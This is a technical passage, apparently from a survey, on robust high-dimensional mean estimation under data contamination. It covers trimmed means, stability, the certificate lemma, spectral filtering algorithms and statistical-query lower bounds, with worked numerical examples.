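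For bounded variance in one dimension, the argument gives the exact floor. Deleting a share T of a distribution with variance at most 1 moves its mean by at most √(T/(1−T)). Under Huber contamination, T is at most ε/(1−ε), so the candidate means all lie in an interval of length at most 2√(ε/(1−2ε)). The midpoint of the candidate means is therefore wrong by at most √(ε/(1−2ε)), which at ε = 0.01 is 0.101, the same error that the clusters at 10 and −10 made unavoidable.

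Resilience also leads to an estimator for finite samples. Steinhardt and colleagues search for any resilient subset of (1−ε)n points and report its mean. Suppose 900 of 1,000 points are clean and the search returns a different resilient set of 900. The two sets share at least 800 points, or eight-ninths of each, so both means are close to the mean of the shared points. The error is therefore at most twice the resilience at level ε/(1−ε), which is one-ninth here. The chosen set may contain up to 100 bad points, but deleting them would barely move its mean. However, searching through all subsets takes exponential time.

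### What the trimmed mean achieves

In one dimension, a much simpler estimator, the trimmed mean, is enough. It discards the k smallest and k largest values and averages the rest. John Tukey proposed it in 1962 for samples with outliers.

In the earlier example of ten measurements, an adversary under strong contamination moved the two lowest values, −1.5 and −1.0, to 3. Trimming two values from each end removes both bad points, but it also removes −0.7 and −0.4, which are now the lowest. The remaining six values are the clean data without their four lowest values, and they average 0.6, compared with 0.85 for the sample mean and 0.55 for the median.

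Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, prove that the trimmed mean of a contaminated sample always lies between two trimmed means of the clean sample, each of which drops about 2εn points from one end and only a few from the other. The error from contamination is therefore at most roughly the resilience at level 2ε.

Let ν_p be the p-th root of the p-th moment. With εn + log(4/α) points trimmed from each end, up to rounding, the error is with probability at least 1 − α at most a constant times

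inf over p ≥ 1 of ν_p · ε^(1−1/p) + inf over 1 ≤ q ≤ 2 of ν_q · (log(4/α)/n)^(1−1/q).

The left-hand term is the floor and the right-hand term is sampling error. Oliveira and colleagues show that no estimator can improve on either by more than a constant factor. The statistician needs to know ε to decide how much to trim, but not how many moments exist, because the bound automatically holds for the best p. Finite variance is enough for the best rate of sampling error, but higher moments still lower the floor.

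Lugosi and Mendelson obtain the same orders for bounded variance and sub-Gaussian data with a variant that moves extreme values to a cutoff instead of deleting them. It uses one half of the sample to set the cutoffs and averages the other half. The method needs only an upper bound on ε, but its guarantee then depends on that bound rather than the true ε. The guarantee is also loose: for bounded variance at ε = 0.01, the explicit constants allow an error of 2.8 standard deviations, while the floor is 0.1. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales with ε but gives little indication of its size in practice.

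### Why exact Gaussians have a lower floor

The floor is of order ε for exactly Gaussian data and ε√log(1/ε) for the whole sub-Gaussian class, which includes lopsided distributions. The larger rate is easy to mistake for the Gaussian floor, partly because the known fast algorithms have errors of that order even on Gaussian data.

If the clean data may come from any sub-Gaussian distribution, either the cluster at 3 or the one at −3 could belong to them. A statistician who knows that the clean data are Gaussian can dismiss both clusters, so the adversary has to keep most of its points about one standard deviation from the centre, where each has less effect on the mean.

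Using the median to estimate the mean relies on knowing that the distribution is symmetric, with half of it on each side of the mean. For skewed data, the median can differ from the mean even without contamination. For example, waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 have a median of 0.69, and collecting more clean data does not remove this error.

The effect of heavier trimming depends on the distribution of the clean data. On Gaussian data with 1% strong contamination, a mean that trims 1% from each end has a worst-case error of 0.049 in large samples. Trimming 25% from each end reduces this to 0.027, close to the median's 0.025. But on uncontaminated exponential data, the lighter trimming gives an error of 0.04 and the heavier trimming gives 0.26.

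*Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints* (Prasadan and Neykov, 2024) shows that, under strong contamination, the smallest achievable error from contamination is of order ε√log(1/ε) if the noise is sub-Gaussian but otherwise unknown. If the statistician knows the noise distribution, or knows that it is symmetric, an error of order ε is possible, as with Gaussian noise.

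Symmetry lowers the floor even when the tails are heavy. Peng, Prasadan and Neykov (2026), in *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise*, assume only finite variance and find a floor of order √ε when the noise distribution is unknown, but of order ε when it is symmetric or known. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these floors are 0.1 and 0.01. Heavy tails therefore raise the floor by making asymmetry in the clean data hard to distinguish from asymmetry created by contamination. If the clean data are symmetric, the statistician can limit the influence of distant points equally on both sides without introducing bias.

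The median alone does not achieve this. If each clean point is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the mean is 0, but a slight excess of bad points on the right moves the median to 1. Peng and colleagues instead use an estimator based on Huber's loss, which treats nearby points as the ordinary mean does and limits the influence of distant ones. When the noise is lopsided but its distribution is known, they subtract a fresh random draw of the noise from each observation. This leaves the mean plus the difference of two independent draws, which is symmetric, so the symmetric case applies. These results require ε to be below a small constant, and the procedure is too slow for practical use in high dimensions.

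### Dimension-free bounds

The one-dimensional lower bounds still apply in many dimensions, and Lugosi and Mendelson prove that the extra directions need not add to the error from contamination. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, tr Σ the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, and λ₁ the largest variance in any direction. For any distribution with finite variance, their estimator has, with probability at least 1 − α, an error of at most a constant times

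√(tr Σ/n) + √(λ₁ · log(1/α)/n) + √(λ₁ε).

The dimension d does not appear in the bound. The contamination term depends on the covariance only through λ₁, and for sub-Gaussian data it improves to ε√log(1/ε) · √λ₁.

Their estimator applies the one-dimensional method in every direction. For each unit vector v, it projects the data onto v, pulls extreme values in to cutoffs and averages the result. This restricts the mean to a slab, the region between two parallel hyperplanes perpendicular to v. The estimate is a point that lies in all the slabs. Because the cutoffs have to work in every direction, the method widens them by an amount Q. It tries powers of two for Q and takes the smallest for which the slabs for that value and all larger ones have a common point.

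The Gaussian bound of Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy, described earlier, has the same sampling terms but a contamination term of ε√λ₁. The contamination terms of the two bounds differ by a factor of √log(1/ε), which is 2.1 at ε = 0.01 and 3.0 at ε = 0.0001. Both bounds are optimal up to constants for their own class of distributions. Trimming can discard the structure that makes a Gaussian easier to estimate, so Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy use medians instead. In each direction v, they average the median of the projected data over many small random changes to v. The estimate is the point whose projections best match these smoothed medians in the worst direction. Because of the smoothing, their proof doesn't need to cover the sphere with a grid of directions, which would bring d back into the bound.

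The assumption about the tails also determines how many bad points an estimator can tolerate before they affect its rate. In the earlier example of a million Gaussian samples in 100 dimensions, the limit was about 10,000. Ignoring constants, it falls to about 4,300 if the clean data are sub-Gaussian, and about 2,200 if they have a bounded fourth moment. It is 100 if only their variance is bounded.

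Lugosi and Mendelson's estimator, like the Gaussian one, takes time exponential in d, and they asked whether a fast algorithm could match their bound for finite variance. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020) found one in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*. It divides the data at random into groups, averages each group, and runs a fast robust estimator on the averages. For distributions with more moments, *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) gives fast methods that reach the best dimension-free rate when the covariance is known or the variance is the same in every direction. These methods don't need the number of moments as an input. For a general unknown covariance, their error bound has an additional term of order √(λ₁ε), so extra moments no longer improve its dependence on ε.

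## How spectral filtering removes harmful outliers

Filters estimate the mean by finding the direction in which the data vary most, removing extreme points along it, and repeating until no direction has abnormal variance. This avoids the exponentially long search over directions that makes estimators such as Tukey's median impractical in high dimensions.

### Outliers that look normal one by one

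A standard Gaussian point in d = 10,000 dimensions usually lies about √d = 100 from the mean, because its squared distance is the sum of 10,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7, so nearly all clean points lie in a thin shell between 97 and 103 from the mean.

The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues starts by deleting points that are too far out. It measures the distance between every pair of points and deletes any point that is much more than √d away from more than a fraction 2ε of the others. With high probability this deletes no clean points, but it keeps any outlier at a distance of about 100, the same distance as the clean points.

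Suppose that ε = 0.05, d = 10,000, and the adversary puts all the outliers at one point 100 away from the true mean. Each outlier is about as far from the mean as a typical clean sample, but together they shift the sample mean by 0.05 × 100 = 5. In general, outliers placed this way at distance √d shift it by ε√d. The unavoidable error at this ε is of order 0.1.

If the adversary instead places the outliers at the same distance in random directions, they mostly cancel out. With 4 million samples, 200,000 such outliers move the mean by only about 0.01. No algorithm could reliably tell them from clean points, but Diakonikolas and Kane point out that an estimator only has to deal with the "consequential outliers", those that can move the estimate significantly.

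Between these extremes, the adversary could divide the outliers equally among k perpendicular directions while keeping them 100 away from the mean. The shift is then 5/√k, which is 0.5 for 100 directions and 0.05 for 10,000. Outliers at a typical distance from the mean do serious harm only if many of them lie in roughly the same direction.

### Why harmful outliers inflate the variance

If a share ε of the data shifts the mean by Δ in some direction, those points must lie an average of Δ/ε away in that direction. Variance depends on squared distance, so these points increase it by roughly ε(Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε. A large shift therefore requires a much larger increase in variance.

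In the example with all the outliers at one point, the variance along their direction rises from 1 to about 476. The clean points contribute 0.95, and the gap between them and the outliers contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 100² = 475. Suppose instead that the adversary makes the outliers by moving ordinary Gaussian points 1.7 in one direction. They shift the mean by 0.09 and add only 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.7² ≈ 0.14 to the variance.

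| Position of the outliers (ε = 0.05, d = 10,000) | Shift of the mean | Largest variance in any direction |
|---|---|---|
| All at one point, 100 away | 5 | 476 |
| Split among 100 perpendicular directions, 100 away | 0.5 | 6 |
| Split among 10,000 perpendicular directions, 100 away | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian points moved 1.7 in one direction | 0.09 | 1.14 |

Finding the direction of largest variance is easy even in 10,000 dimensions. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, the variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv. The vector that maximises it is the top eigenvector of Σ, and the maximum is the top eigenvalue. A standard way to approximate both is to multiply a random vector by Σ repeatedly. No comparably fast method is known for medians. The variance is a poor estimate of spread when outliers are present because it is sensitive to them, but a filter uses this sensitivity to find them.

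### Stability

The variance test works only if the clean data have the right variance in every direction, and continue to have it after the adversary has deleted some of them. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, the second chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook, turns this requirement into a definition. A set S of clean points is (ε, δ)-stable around the true mean μ if, for every unit vector v and every subset S′ containing at least a share 1 − ε of S,

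- the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is at most δ in absolute value, and
- the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ differs from 1 by at most δ²/ε.

The condition on the average is essentially resilience, the property behind the slower estimators described earlier. The condition on the squares is new and makes a fast algorithm possible. According to *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, the known efficient methods guarantee an error of order δ/√ε instead of δ when they assume resilience alone. The limit δ²/ε on the change in variance comes from the same calculation as before. If a share ε of the points contributes δ to the mean, those points lie about δ/ε away, so they contribute about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance.

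For a standard Gaussian with ε = 0.05, deleting the top 5% of the distribution in one direction moves the mean by 0.109. Deleting the most extreme 5%, half from each tail, lowers the variance from 1 to 0.76. Both changes are within the limits for δ = 0.11, so the distribution is (0.05, 0.11)-stable. If the variance is 1 in every direction, the smallest valid δ for sub-Gaussian data, or for data with a bounded k-th moment, is of the same order as the floor given earlier for each class.

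A random sample of sub-Gaussian data needs about d/ε² points, up to logarithmic factors, to inherit this property. In the running example, that is about 4 million points.

If the clean distribution merely has variance at most 1 in every direction, δ is of order √ε, and about d/ε points are enough. However, the sample may then be unstable. For example, if a distribution produces an enormous vector with probability 1/n, a sample of n points has about a 63% chance of containing at least one, which can ruin the average. But a stable subset contains all but a fraction ε of the clean points, so the analysis counts the remaining clean points as outliers.

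The definition assumes that the clean data have variance 1 in every direction. If the covariance is known but different, the statistician can rescale the data first.

### The certificate lemma

The central result about stability turns the variance test into a guarantee. Suppose the clean sample is (ε, δ)-stable with ε at most 1/3, and an adversary replaces a share ε of it. If the top eigenvalue of the contaminated sample's covariance is at most 1 + λ, then the contaminated sample mean is within

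O(δ + √(ελ))

of the true mean. This holds for any replacements that the adversary makes. Diakonikolas and Kane note that every known robust mean estimation algorithm of this kind relies on the lemma or a variant of it.

The proof separates the contaminated sample into the surviving clean points, with mean μ_G and covariance Σ_G, and the bad points, with mean μ_B and covariance Σ_B. The covariance of the whole sample is then

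Σ = (1−ε)Σ_G + εΣ_B + ε(1−ε)(μ_G − μ_B)(μ_G − μ_B)ᵀ.

The last term comes from the gap between the two means. Let D be the size of that gap and v the unit vector along it. The variance of the whole sample along v is at most 1 + λ, since no direction has more variance than the top eigenvector. The bad points' own variance cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves

1 + λ ≥ (1−ε)vᵀΣ_G v + ε(1−ε)D².

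The surviving clean points are a subset of the kind covered by stability, so their variance along v is at least 1 − O(δ²/ε). Substituting this and rearranging shows that εD² is at most of order λ + δ²/ε, and hence

D = O(√(λ/ε) + δ/ε).

The sample mean equals μ_G + ε(μ_B − μ_G). Stability guarantees that μ_G is within δ of the true mean, and the bad points move the average by a further εD, so the sample mean is within δ + εD of the true mean.

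For a large Gaussian sample at ε = 0.05, this argument with explicit constants bounds the error by 5.1 when the top eigenvalue is 476, close to the error of 5 that the clustered outliers cause. The bound falls to 0.26 when the top eigenvalue is 1.14 and to 0.23 when it is exactly 1. It stays above zero because the adversary can delete clean points from the tails, which lowers the variance, and then use outliers to bring it back up to 1.

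The same lemma applies to weighted averages in which no point has a weight above 1/((1−ε)n). One such weighting, which gives equal weight to the surviving clean points and none to the others, is guaranteed to pass the variance test. The difficulty is finding a passing weighting without knowing which points are clean.

### The filter

A filter starts with the whole sample and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean m and the covariance of the remaining points, and find the top eigenvector v and its eigenvalue.
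2. If the eigenvalue is at most a threshold 1 + λ, return m.
3. Otherwise, give every point x the score g(x) = (v·(x − m))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
4. Remove or down-weight points with high scores, and return to step 1.

In the running example, v points towards the cluster of outliers, which shifts the mean by 5 in that direction. The outliers are 95 from this contaminated mean, so each scores 95² = 9,025. A typical clean point is about 5 away on the other side of the mean, and the average clean score is 26. The outliers make up 5% of the data but 95% of the total score.

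Suppose the filter removes each point with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. It then removes all 200,000 outliers in the first round, along with about 11,000 of the 3.8 million clean points. The variance along v falls back to about 1, and the filter returns a mean with almost no error from contamination.

Extreme outliers can slow filtering down. If one point is 1,000 times as far out as the rest, its score is a million times theirs, and the round removes little else. An adversary could force many rounds by placing outliers at many such distances. This is one reason to delete points that are obviously too far away before filtering.

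Algorithms for related problems use the same loop. For example, when only a few coordinates of the mean are nonzero, *A Sub-Quadratic Time Algorithm for Robust Sparse Mean Estimation* (2024) scores points by a combination of many small deviations in the covariance, since these can matter together even if no single direction stands out. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) also filters in rounds, and each round deletes at least one point, so there are at most n rounds.

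### Why each round removes more outliers than clean points

Clean points and outliers overlap, so a filter cannot avoid removing some clean points. An earlier filter for learning linear classifiers from corrupted data was designed to remove only outliers, and Diakonikolas and Kane explain that its error therefore grew with the logarithm of the dimension. Their own filters are designed to remove at least as many outliers as clean points.

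Using the scores directly does not always achieve this. At ε = 0.05, for example, outliers that are Gaussian points moved 3.24 in one direction raise the variance there to 1.5 but have only 35% of the total score. Each clean point has a low score, but there are 19 times as many of them. Removing points in proportion to their scores would therefore remove more clean points than outliers.

The remedy is to set all but the highest εn scores to zero. In this example, that raises the outliers' share of the total score to about 81%.

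The proof that this works in general compares two totals. The average score of all the points is the variance along v, which is 1 + λ. Stability keeps the average clean score close to 1, and the certificate lemma ensures that m is close enough to the true mean not to change this much. The bad points must therefore account for most of the excess, and their scores add up to at least (2/3)nλ.

Stability also limits the highest clean scores. Deleting a fraction ε of the clean points can change the variance by at most δ²/ε, so the εn highest clean scores add up to at most about 2nδ²/ε. If λ is at least 8δ²/ε, the outliers' scores add up to at least (16/3)nδ²/ε, more than twice that bound. There are at most εn outliers, so the εn highest scores overall add up to at least as much as the outliers' scores. Outliers therefore account for more than half of the total that remains when all other scores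 are set to zero.

The constants in this proof are conservative, and filters often work at lower thresholds than those the proof covers. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.11, the condition on λ corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 2.9. The proof also requires ε to be small compared with δ.

### Tail bounds, random removal and reweighting

If the shape of the clean distribution is known, the filter can choose a fixed cutoff in each round. In a large Gaussian sample, at most a share e^(−t²/2) of the clean points lie more than 2t + 2 from the true mean along any direction. The filter widens this distance by an amount of order √(ελ) to allow for error in m, then looks for a value of t at which a share of more than 4e^(−t²/2) of all the data lies beyond the widened cutoff. It removes every point beyond that cutoff, of which at most about a quarter can be clean.

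For the cluster of outliers, a cutoff of t = 3 is enough. At most 1.1% of clean data would lie beyond it, but 5% of the sample does, which is more than four times that bound (4.4%). Such a cutoff always exists when the variance is too high, because otherwise the bad points would be too few or too close to the mean to raise the variance that much.

This method is deterministic but requires knowing how quickly the tails fall. If the statistician knows only that the variance is bounded, filters of this type seem to have an error larger than the best possible by a logarithmic factor.

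Randomised filters avoid this problem by relying on stability alone. In each round, they remove each point with probability f(x)/f_max, where f(x) is its score after the zeroing step and f_max is the highest score. Each round removes at least as many bad points as clean ones in expectation, so the number of bad points remaining plus the number of clean points removed so far never rises on average. This sum starts at no more than εn and cannot be negative, so with probability at least two thirds it always stays below 3εn, and so does the number of clean points removed.

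In the running example, the filter therefore has at least a two-thirds chance of never removing more than 600,000 of the 3.8 million clean points. The certificate lemma then guarantees an error of order δ if the clean data are stable at level 4ε. Removing points independently makes the probability of failure exponentially small in εn.

A simpler option is to draw one random number between 0 and f_max and remove every point whose score is at least that high. This gives a less reliable guarantee than independent removal, but Diakonikolas and Kane suggest that it may work better in practice. If it does badly in some runs, it must do correspondingly better in others. On real datasets with added outliers, it typically finishes in a few rounds.

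Reweighting removes the randomness by multiplying each point's weight by 1 − f(x)/f_max. Clean points never lose more total weight than bad points, which started with only a share ε, so the guarantee holds in every run. However, the algorithm can be slow. Each round is guaranteed to reduce only one point's weight to zero, that of the highest-scoring point, so the algorithm may need about εn rounds, or 200,000 in the example.

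When outliers lie in many directions, a filter that uses one eigenvector at a time may also need many rounds. Quantum entropy scoring, introduced in 2019, handles several directions at once. It computes a matrix U proportional to exp(αΣ), where α is a positive constant, and gives each point the score (x − m)ᵀU(x − m). Every direction contributes to the score, and those with high variance count most. Oliveira and colleagues describe a method based on this approach as the fastest known, with a running time proportional to nd up to logarithmic factors, which is about the time needed to read the data.

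### Searching for the weights directly

Instead of removing points round by round, an algorithm can treat the weights as the unknowns in an optimisation problem. The permitted weights form a convex set, which normally makes such problems easy, but the variance test is not convex because changing the weights also changes the mean around which the variance is measured.

Diakonikolas and colleagues avoided this problem in their original work. When a weighting has too much variance along some direction v, their algorithm holds its mean m fixed and computes the weighted average of (v·(x − m))². Because m is fixed, this average is linear in the weights. It is high for the current weighting and lower for the one that gives equal weight to the surviving clean points. A flat boundary therefore separates the two, and the algorithm can discard every weighting on the current one's side. The ellipsoid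 method, a standard technique in convex optimisation, repeats this step until it finds weights that pass the test. It takes polynomial time and needs only stability, but it is slow in practice.

Later algorithms lower the top eigenvalue by adjusting the weights a little at a time. Because the problem is not convex, such a method could get stuck at poor weights that no small adjustment improves. Earlier work cited by Oliveira and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when ε is below 1/3, but that above this level a method can get stuck arbitrarily far from the best solution. Oliveira and colleagues explain the guarantee below 1/3 by relating the problem to a hidden convex one that measures variance around the true mean. The algorithm cannot compute that variance, but the top eigenvector of the observed covariance gives a good enough direction for adjusting the weights. In experiments,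 all four methods they tested showed the same limit of 1/3.

The method of Lai, Rao and Vempala applies the certificate idea to part of the space. Once it has deleted the most extreme points, the total variance is close to d, so at least half of the eigenvalues must be close to 1 or lower. The sample mean is reliable in those directions, so the algorithm keeps it there and repeats the process in the remaining half of the dimensions. With d = 10,000, this takes about 13 halvings. The squared errors from the stages add up, so the total error grows with √(log d).

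### Choosing the threshold

The threshold determines how far undetected outliers can shift the mean. A common implementation for Gaussian data with known covariance stops when the top eigenvalue falls below 1 + 3ε·log(1/ε), which is 1.45 at ε = 0.05. Outliers moved by about 3 in one direction would pass this test and shift the mean by 0.15. If the statistician knows only that the variance is at most 1, the threshold has to be a constant. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) uses 9, which would allow outliers 13 away to shift the mean by 0.65.

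A threshold can also be too low for the number of samples. With finite data, even clean Gaussian points vary more in some directions than in others, and the top eigenvalue of their covariance is about (1 + √(d/n))². This is 1.10 in the example with 4 million samples, but 4 when n equals d.

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) shows what happens when a filter's threshold ignores the sample size. The experiment used 500 samples in 500 dimensions with ε = 0.1, for which the usual threshold is 1.69. Even clean data exceeds that threshold at this sample size, so the filter kept removing points after it should have stopped. Its average error was 13.49, compared with 2.47 for the unfiltered sample mean. Raising the threshold to allow for the sample size reduced the error to 1.07, close to the 1.05 expected from averaging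 only the 450 clean points. The corrected filter took 0.2 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for a method that adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

If the tail bound is too cautious, the filter can leave outliers in the data. In their 2017 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues report that a naive implementation of their original algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic cases. They improved it by measuring distances along v from the median, since the mean may be contaminated. They also adjusted the tail bound automatically until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected number of outliers. On Gaussian data with ε = 0.1 and between 100 and 400 dimensions, the resulting error was almost the same as the error of the clean points' mean.

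### What a filter leaves in the data

When a filter stops, its estimate of the mean is guaranteed to be accurate, provided that the clean data are stable and ε is no larger than assumed, but the remaining points may still include outliers. In the example where the adversary moved Gaussian points by 1.7, the top eigenvalue is 1.14, so a filter with a threshold of 1.45 stops immediately and leaves all 200,000 outliers in the data. The mean it returns is still only 0.09 from the true mean.

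Removing more points would not help much. Suppose the statistician knew the direction of the shift and deleted every point more than 1.7 along it. This would remove 100,000 outliers, half of the total, but also about 169,000 clean points. Losing so many clean points from one side would leave the mean with an error of about 0.07 in the opposite direction.

An adversary who only deletes clean points leaves no outliers to find. Removing the top 10% of a Gaussian in one direction shifts its mean by 0.195 standard deviations and reduces the variance in that direction, so the filter detects nothing unusual. Anderson and Phillips tested this kind of contamination and found that no method did better than the ordinary sample mean.

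A filter can also remove good points. In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial noise to genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. The original data form a rough map of Europe when plotted along their two main directions of variation, but the noise destroyed this map. A filter designed for covariance, which checks fourth moments instead of variances, largely restored it. The filter removed most of the noise, but also some of the real data, particularly from people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset had only four people from Turkey, too few for the filter to distinguish them from contamination.

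## How close efficient algorithms come to the floor

Filters run in polynomial time, and their error does not grow with the dimension. In some settings that error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, but in others slow estimators such as Tukey's median do better. The table gives the error from contamination, up to constant factors.

| Clean data | Adversary | Lowest possible error | Error of efficient algorithms |
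|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 | Replaces points | √ε | √ε |
| Sub-Gaussian, covariance known | Replaces points | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Gaussian, covariance known | Replaces points | ε | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Gaussian, covariance known | Only adds points | ε | ε |
| Gaussian, covariance unknown | Replaces points | ε | √ε, unless there are at least about d² samples |

If the statistician knows the covariance but assumes only that the tails are sub-Gaussian, a filter matches the floor up to a constant factor. When the data are exactly Gaussian, the floor is lower and the filter's error exceeds it by a factor of √log(1/ε), so a better algorithm could help. With an unknown covariance the gap is wider, between √ε and ε, which is a factor of ten at ε = 0.01.

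### What a variance test cannot detect

Suppose ε = 0.01 and the clean data are Gaussian with variance 1. The adversary takes the lowest 1% of the points along some direction and reflects them to the other side of the mean, so that a point at −2.5 moves to 2.5. Every squared distance from the true mean stays the same, but the average rises by 0.053. The variance in that direction falls to 0.997, so a filter that looks for high variance removes nothing. The median along that direction would be wrong by only 0.025.

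The reflected data are lopsided, with a skewness of 0.24 instead of 0. This is easy to check in one dimension, but in d dimensions the statistician does not know which direction to check, and the third moments form an array of d³ averages, or 10¹² for d = 10,000. A more careful adversary could arrange the bad points so that the third moments match those of a Gaussian, which would force the statistician to check the fourth, and so on. How much a fast algorithm can achieve depends on how many moments the adversary can match while still shifting the mean by more than order ε.

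### Statistical query lower bounds

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) answered this question for a broad class of algorithms in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm accesses data only through averages. It chooses a bounded function of a single point, such as whether the point lies beyond a cutoff, and receives the function's average to within some tolerance τ. Estimating this average from data takes about 1/τ² samples. Filters fit this description because they need only means, covariances and the share of points beyond a cutoff. So do many other spectral, moment-based and local-search methods.

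The proof starts in one dimension, with a Gaussian whose mean is ε. Adding a small polynomial to the central part of its density matches its first m moments to those of a Gaussian with mean 0, where m is of order log(1/ε)^(1/4). The altered distribution is within total variation distance ε/100 of the original. An adversary can therefore hide a shift in the mean 100 times as large as the contamination fraction from any test of these moments, whereas the floor is only about 2.5 times that fraction.

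The next step is to hide this distribution in d dimensions. The data follow it along a secret direction v and are standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. An algorithm has to find v to estimate the mean, but averages of products of up to m coordinates do not depend on v. Projecting the data onto a random direction does not help either, because the result is almost certainly exponentially close to a Gaussian. High-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular candidates for v, and a query answered with limited precision can rule out only a few of them. The algorithm therefore needs either exponentially many queries or extremely precise answers.

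An SQ algorithm with error of order ε has complexity at least d raised to a power of order log(1/ε)^(1/4). Even reducing the filter's error by a factor of log(1/ε)^c, for any c between 0 and 1/2, requires complexity at least d raised to a power of order log(1/ε)^(c/2). Therefore, no SQ algorithm that runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε can improve on the filter's rate.

These exponents grow slowly as ε shrinks. Between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.000001, log(1/ε)^(1/4) rises only from 1.5 to 1.9. The theorem rules out a single polynomial that works for every ε, but it implies little about how much computation any particular ε requires.

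Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves error of order ε in time d^(O(√log(1/ε))), for fixed ε. It first runs an ordinary filter, then checks higher moments, up to an order of about √log(1/ε). If one of these moments is too far from its Gaussian value, some polynomial takes extreme values on many of the bad points, and the algorithm removes points where it does. Once the moments agree in almost all directions, a one-dimensional lemma guarantees error of order ε in those directions. A brute-force search handles the few that remain. The algorithm needs about as many samples as it takes steps.

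### What lies outside the SQ model

SQ bounds do not cover methods that use the exact values of individual points in ways that approximate averages cannot imitate. The standard example is Gaussian elimination, a method for solving linear equations. It needs only a modest number of error-free examples to find a hidden parity rule, which depends on whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones. An SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries for the same task. But Gaussian elimination fails when even a small share of the examples are wrong, so it is not an obvious model for a robust estimator. In 2017, every known algorithm with a useful guarantee for learning a contaminated Gaussian was an SQ algorithm or easy to convert into one.

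The bounds are strong evidence that the gap is real, but they do not prove that every polynomial-time algorithm must fail. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) notes that almost all lower bounds then known in robust estimation applied only to restricted classes of algorithms or to particular estimators. It adds that no analogous SQ bound is possible for mean estimation when only bounded moments are assumed, so evidence of hardness in that setting has to come from other kinds of argument.

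The SQ bounds follow from counting queries, so within their class they need no unproven assumption. In particular, they do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that OpenAI's AI refuted that conjecture in October 2026.

### Reaching order ε when the adversary only adds points

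The reflection trick requires the adversary to remove clean points. If the adversary can't remove them, having to match the mean and variance already limits what it can do. The clean data keep their variance of 1, so bad points that leave the total variance at 1 or below can shift the mean by at most ε/√(1−ε), by the calculation behind the certificate lemma.

A filter still cannot reach an error of order ε, because it may be unable to bring the variance down to 1 safely. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the adversary adds points that imitate the clean data's upper tail, beyond 2.33. The variance rises to 1.06, but about half the points beyond 2.33 are clean. The estimated mean is 0.027 too high if the filter keeps all of these points and 0.027 too low if it deletes them all, whereas the median's error is 0.013.

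*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* gets around this by examining on the order of log(1/ε) directions at once. One clean point in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean in a given direction, but only one in 10¹⁰ lies that far out in all of five perpendicular directions. If the bad points distort many directions together, the algorithm can therefore remove them while deleting very few clean points. It has to keep the share of clean points it deletes to order ε/log(1/ε), because deleting them does the same damage as an adversary removing them.

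After this step, bad points can matter only in a subspace whose dimension is of order log(1/ε). In that subspace, the algorithm can run the exponential search described earlier, whose error comes close to 1.77ε. An exponential of log(1/ε) is a power of 1/ε, so the total time is polynomial in d and 1/ε. The guarantee holds even if the adversary inspects the clean sample before adding its points.

The result is mainly theoretical. Its proof requires about d⁶/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 10¹⁶ for d = 100 and ε = 0.01. The proof was designed only to give a polynomial bound, not to minimize the number of samples.

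When ε is small, allowing the adversary to remove points as well as add them only doubles the one-dimensional floor. It hurts polynomial-time SQ algorithms more, because their best achievable error then exceeds ε by a factor that grows as ε shrinks.

Even an adversary who only adds points can increase the number of samples an efficient algorithm needs. Suppose at most k of the mean's d coordinates are nonzero. For a fixed accuracy, about k·log d samples are enough for a fast algorithm on clean data, and for a slow one on contaminated data. The fast algorithms that tolerate contamination need about k²·log d. With k = 100 and d = 1,000,000, that is roughly 1,400 versus 140,000 samples, ignoring constants. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that an SQ algorithm with substantially fewer than k² samples needs a super-polynomial number of queries.

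### The price of an unknown covariance

A variance test depends on knowing the clean variance. Suppose the statistician knows only that it is at most 1 in every direction. With ε = 0.01, the clean data might have variance 0.5 in some direction, and the adversary might place the bad points 7 away from the mean in that direction. The total variance there is then 0.98, within the bound, but the mean has moved by 0.07. In general, bad points at a distance of order 1/√ε can shift the mean by order √ε and still pass the test. Tukey's median does not use the covariance, so its error on Gaussian data stays of order ε.

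This penalty disappears if the statistician assumes only bounded variance, because the floor is then of order √ε anyway. It matters when the clean data have lighter tails. Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, describe √ε as the best known rate for a tractable method when the covariance is arbitrary and unknown. Their method's error is of order ε√log(1/ε) if the covariance is known, or if the variance is the same in every direction but its size is unknown. In the latter case, a direction with extra variance can be detected by comparing it with the others.

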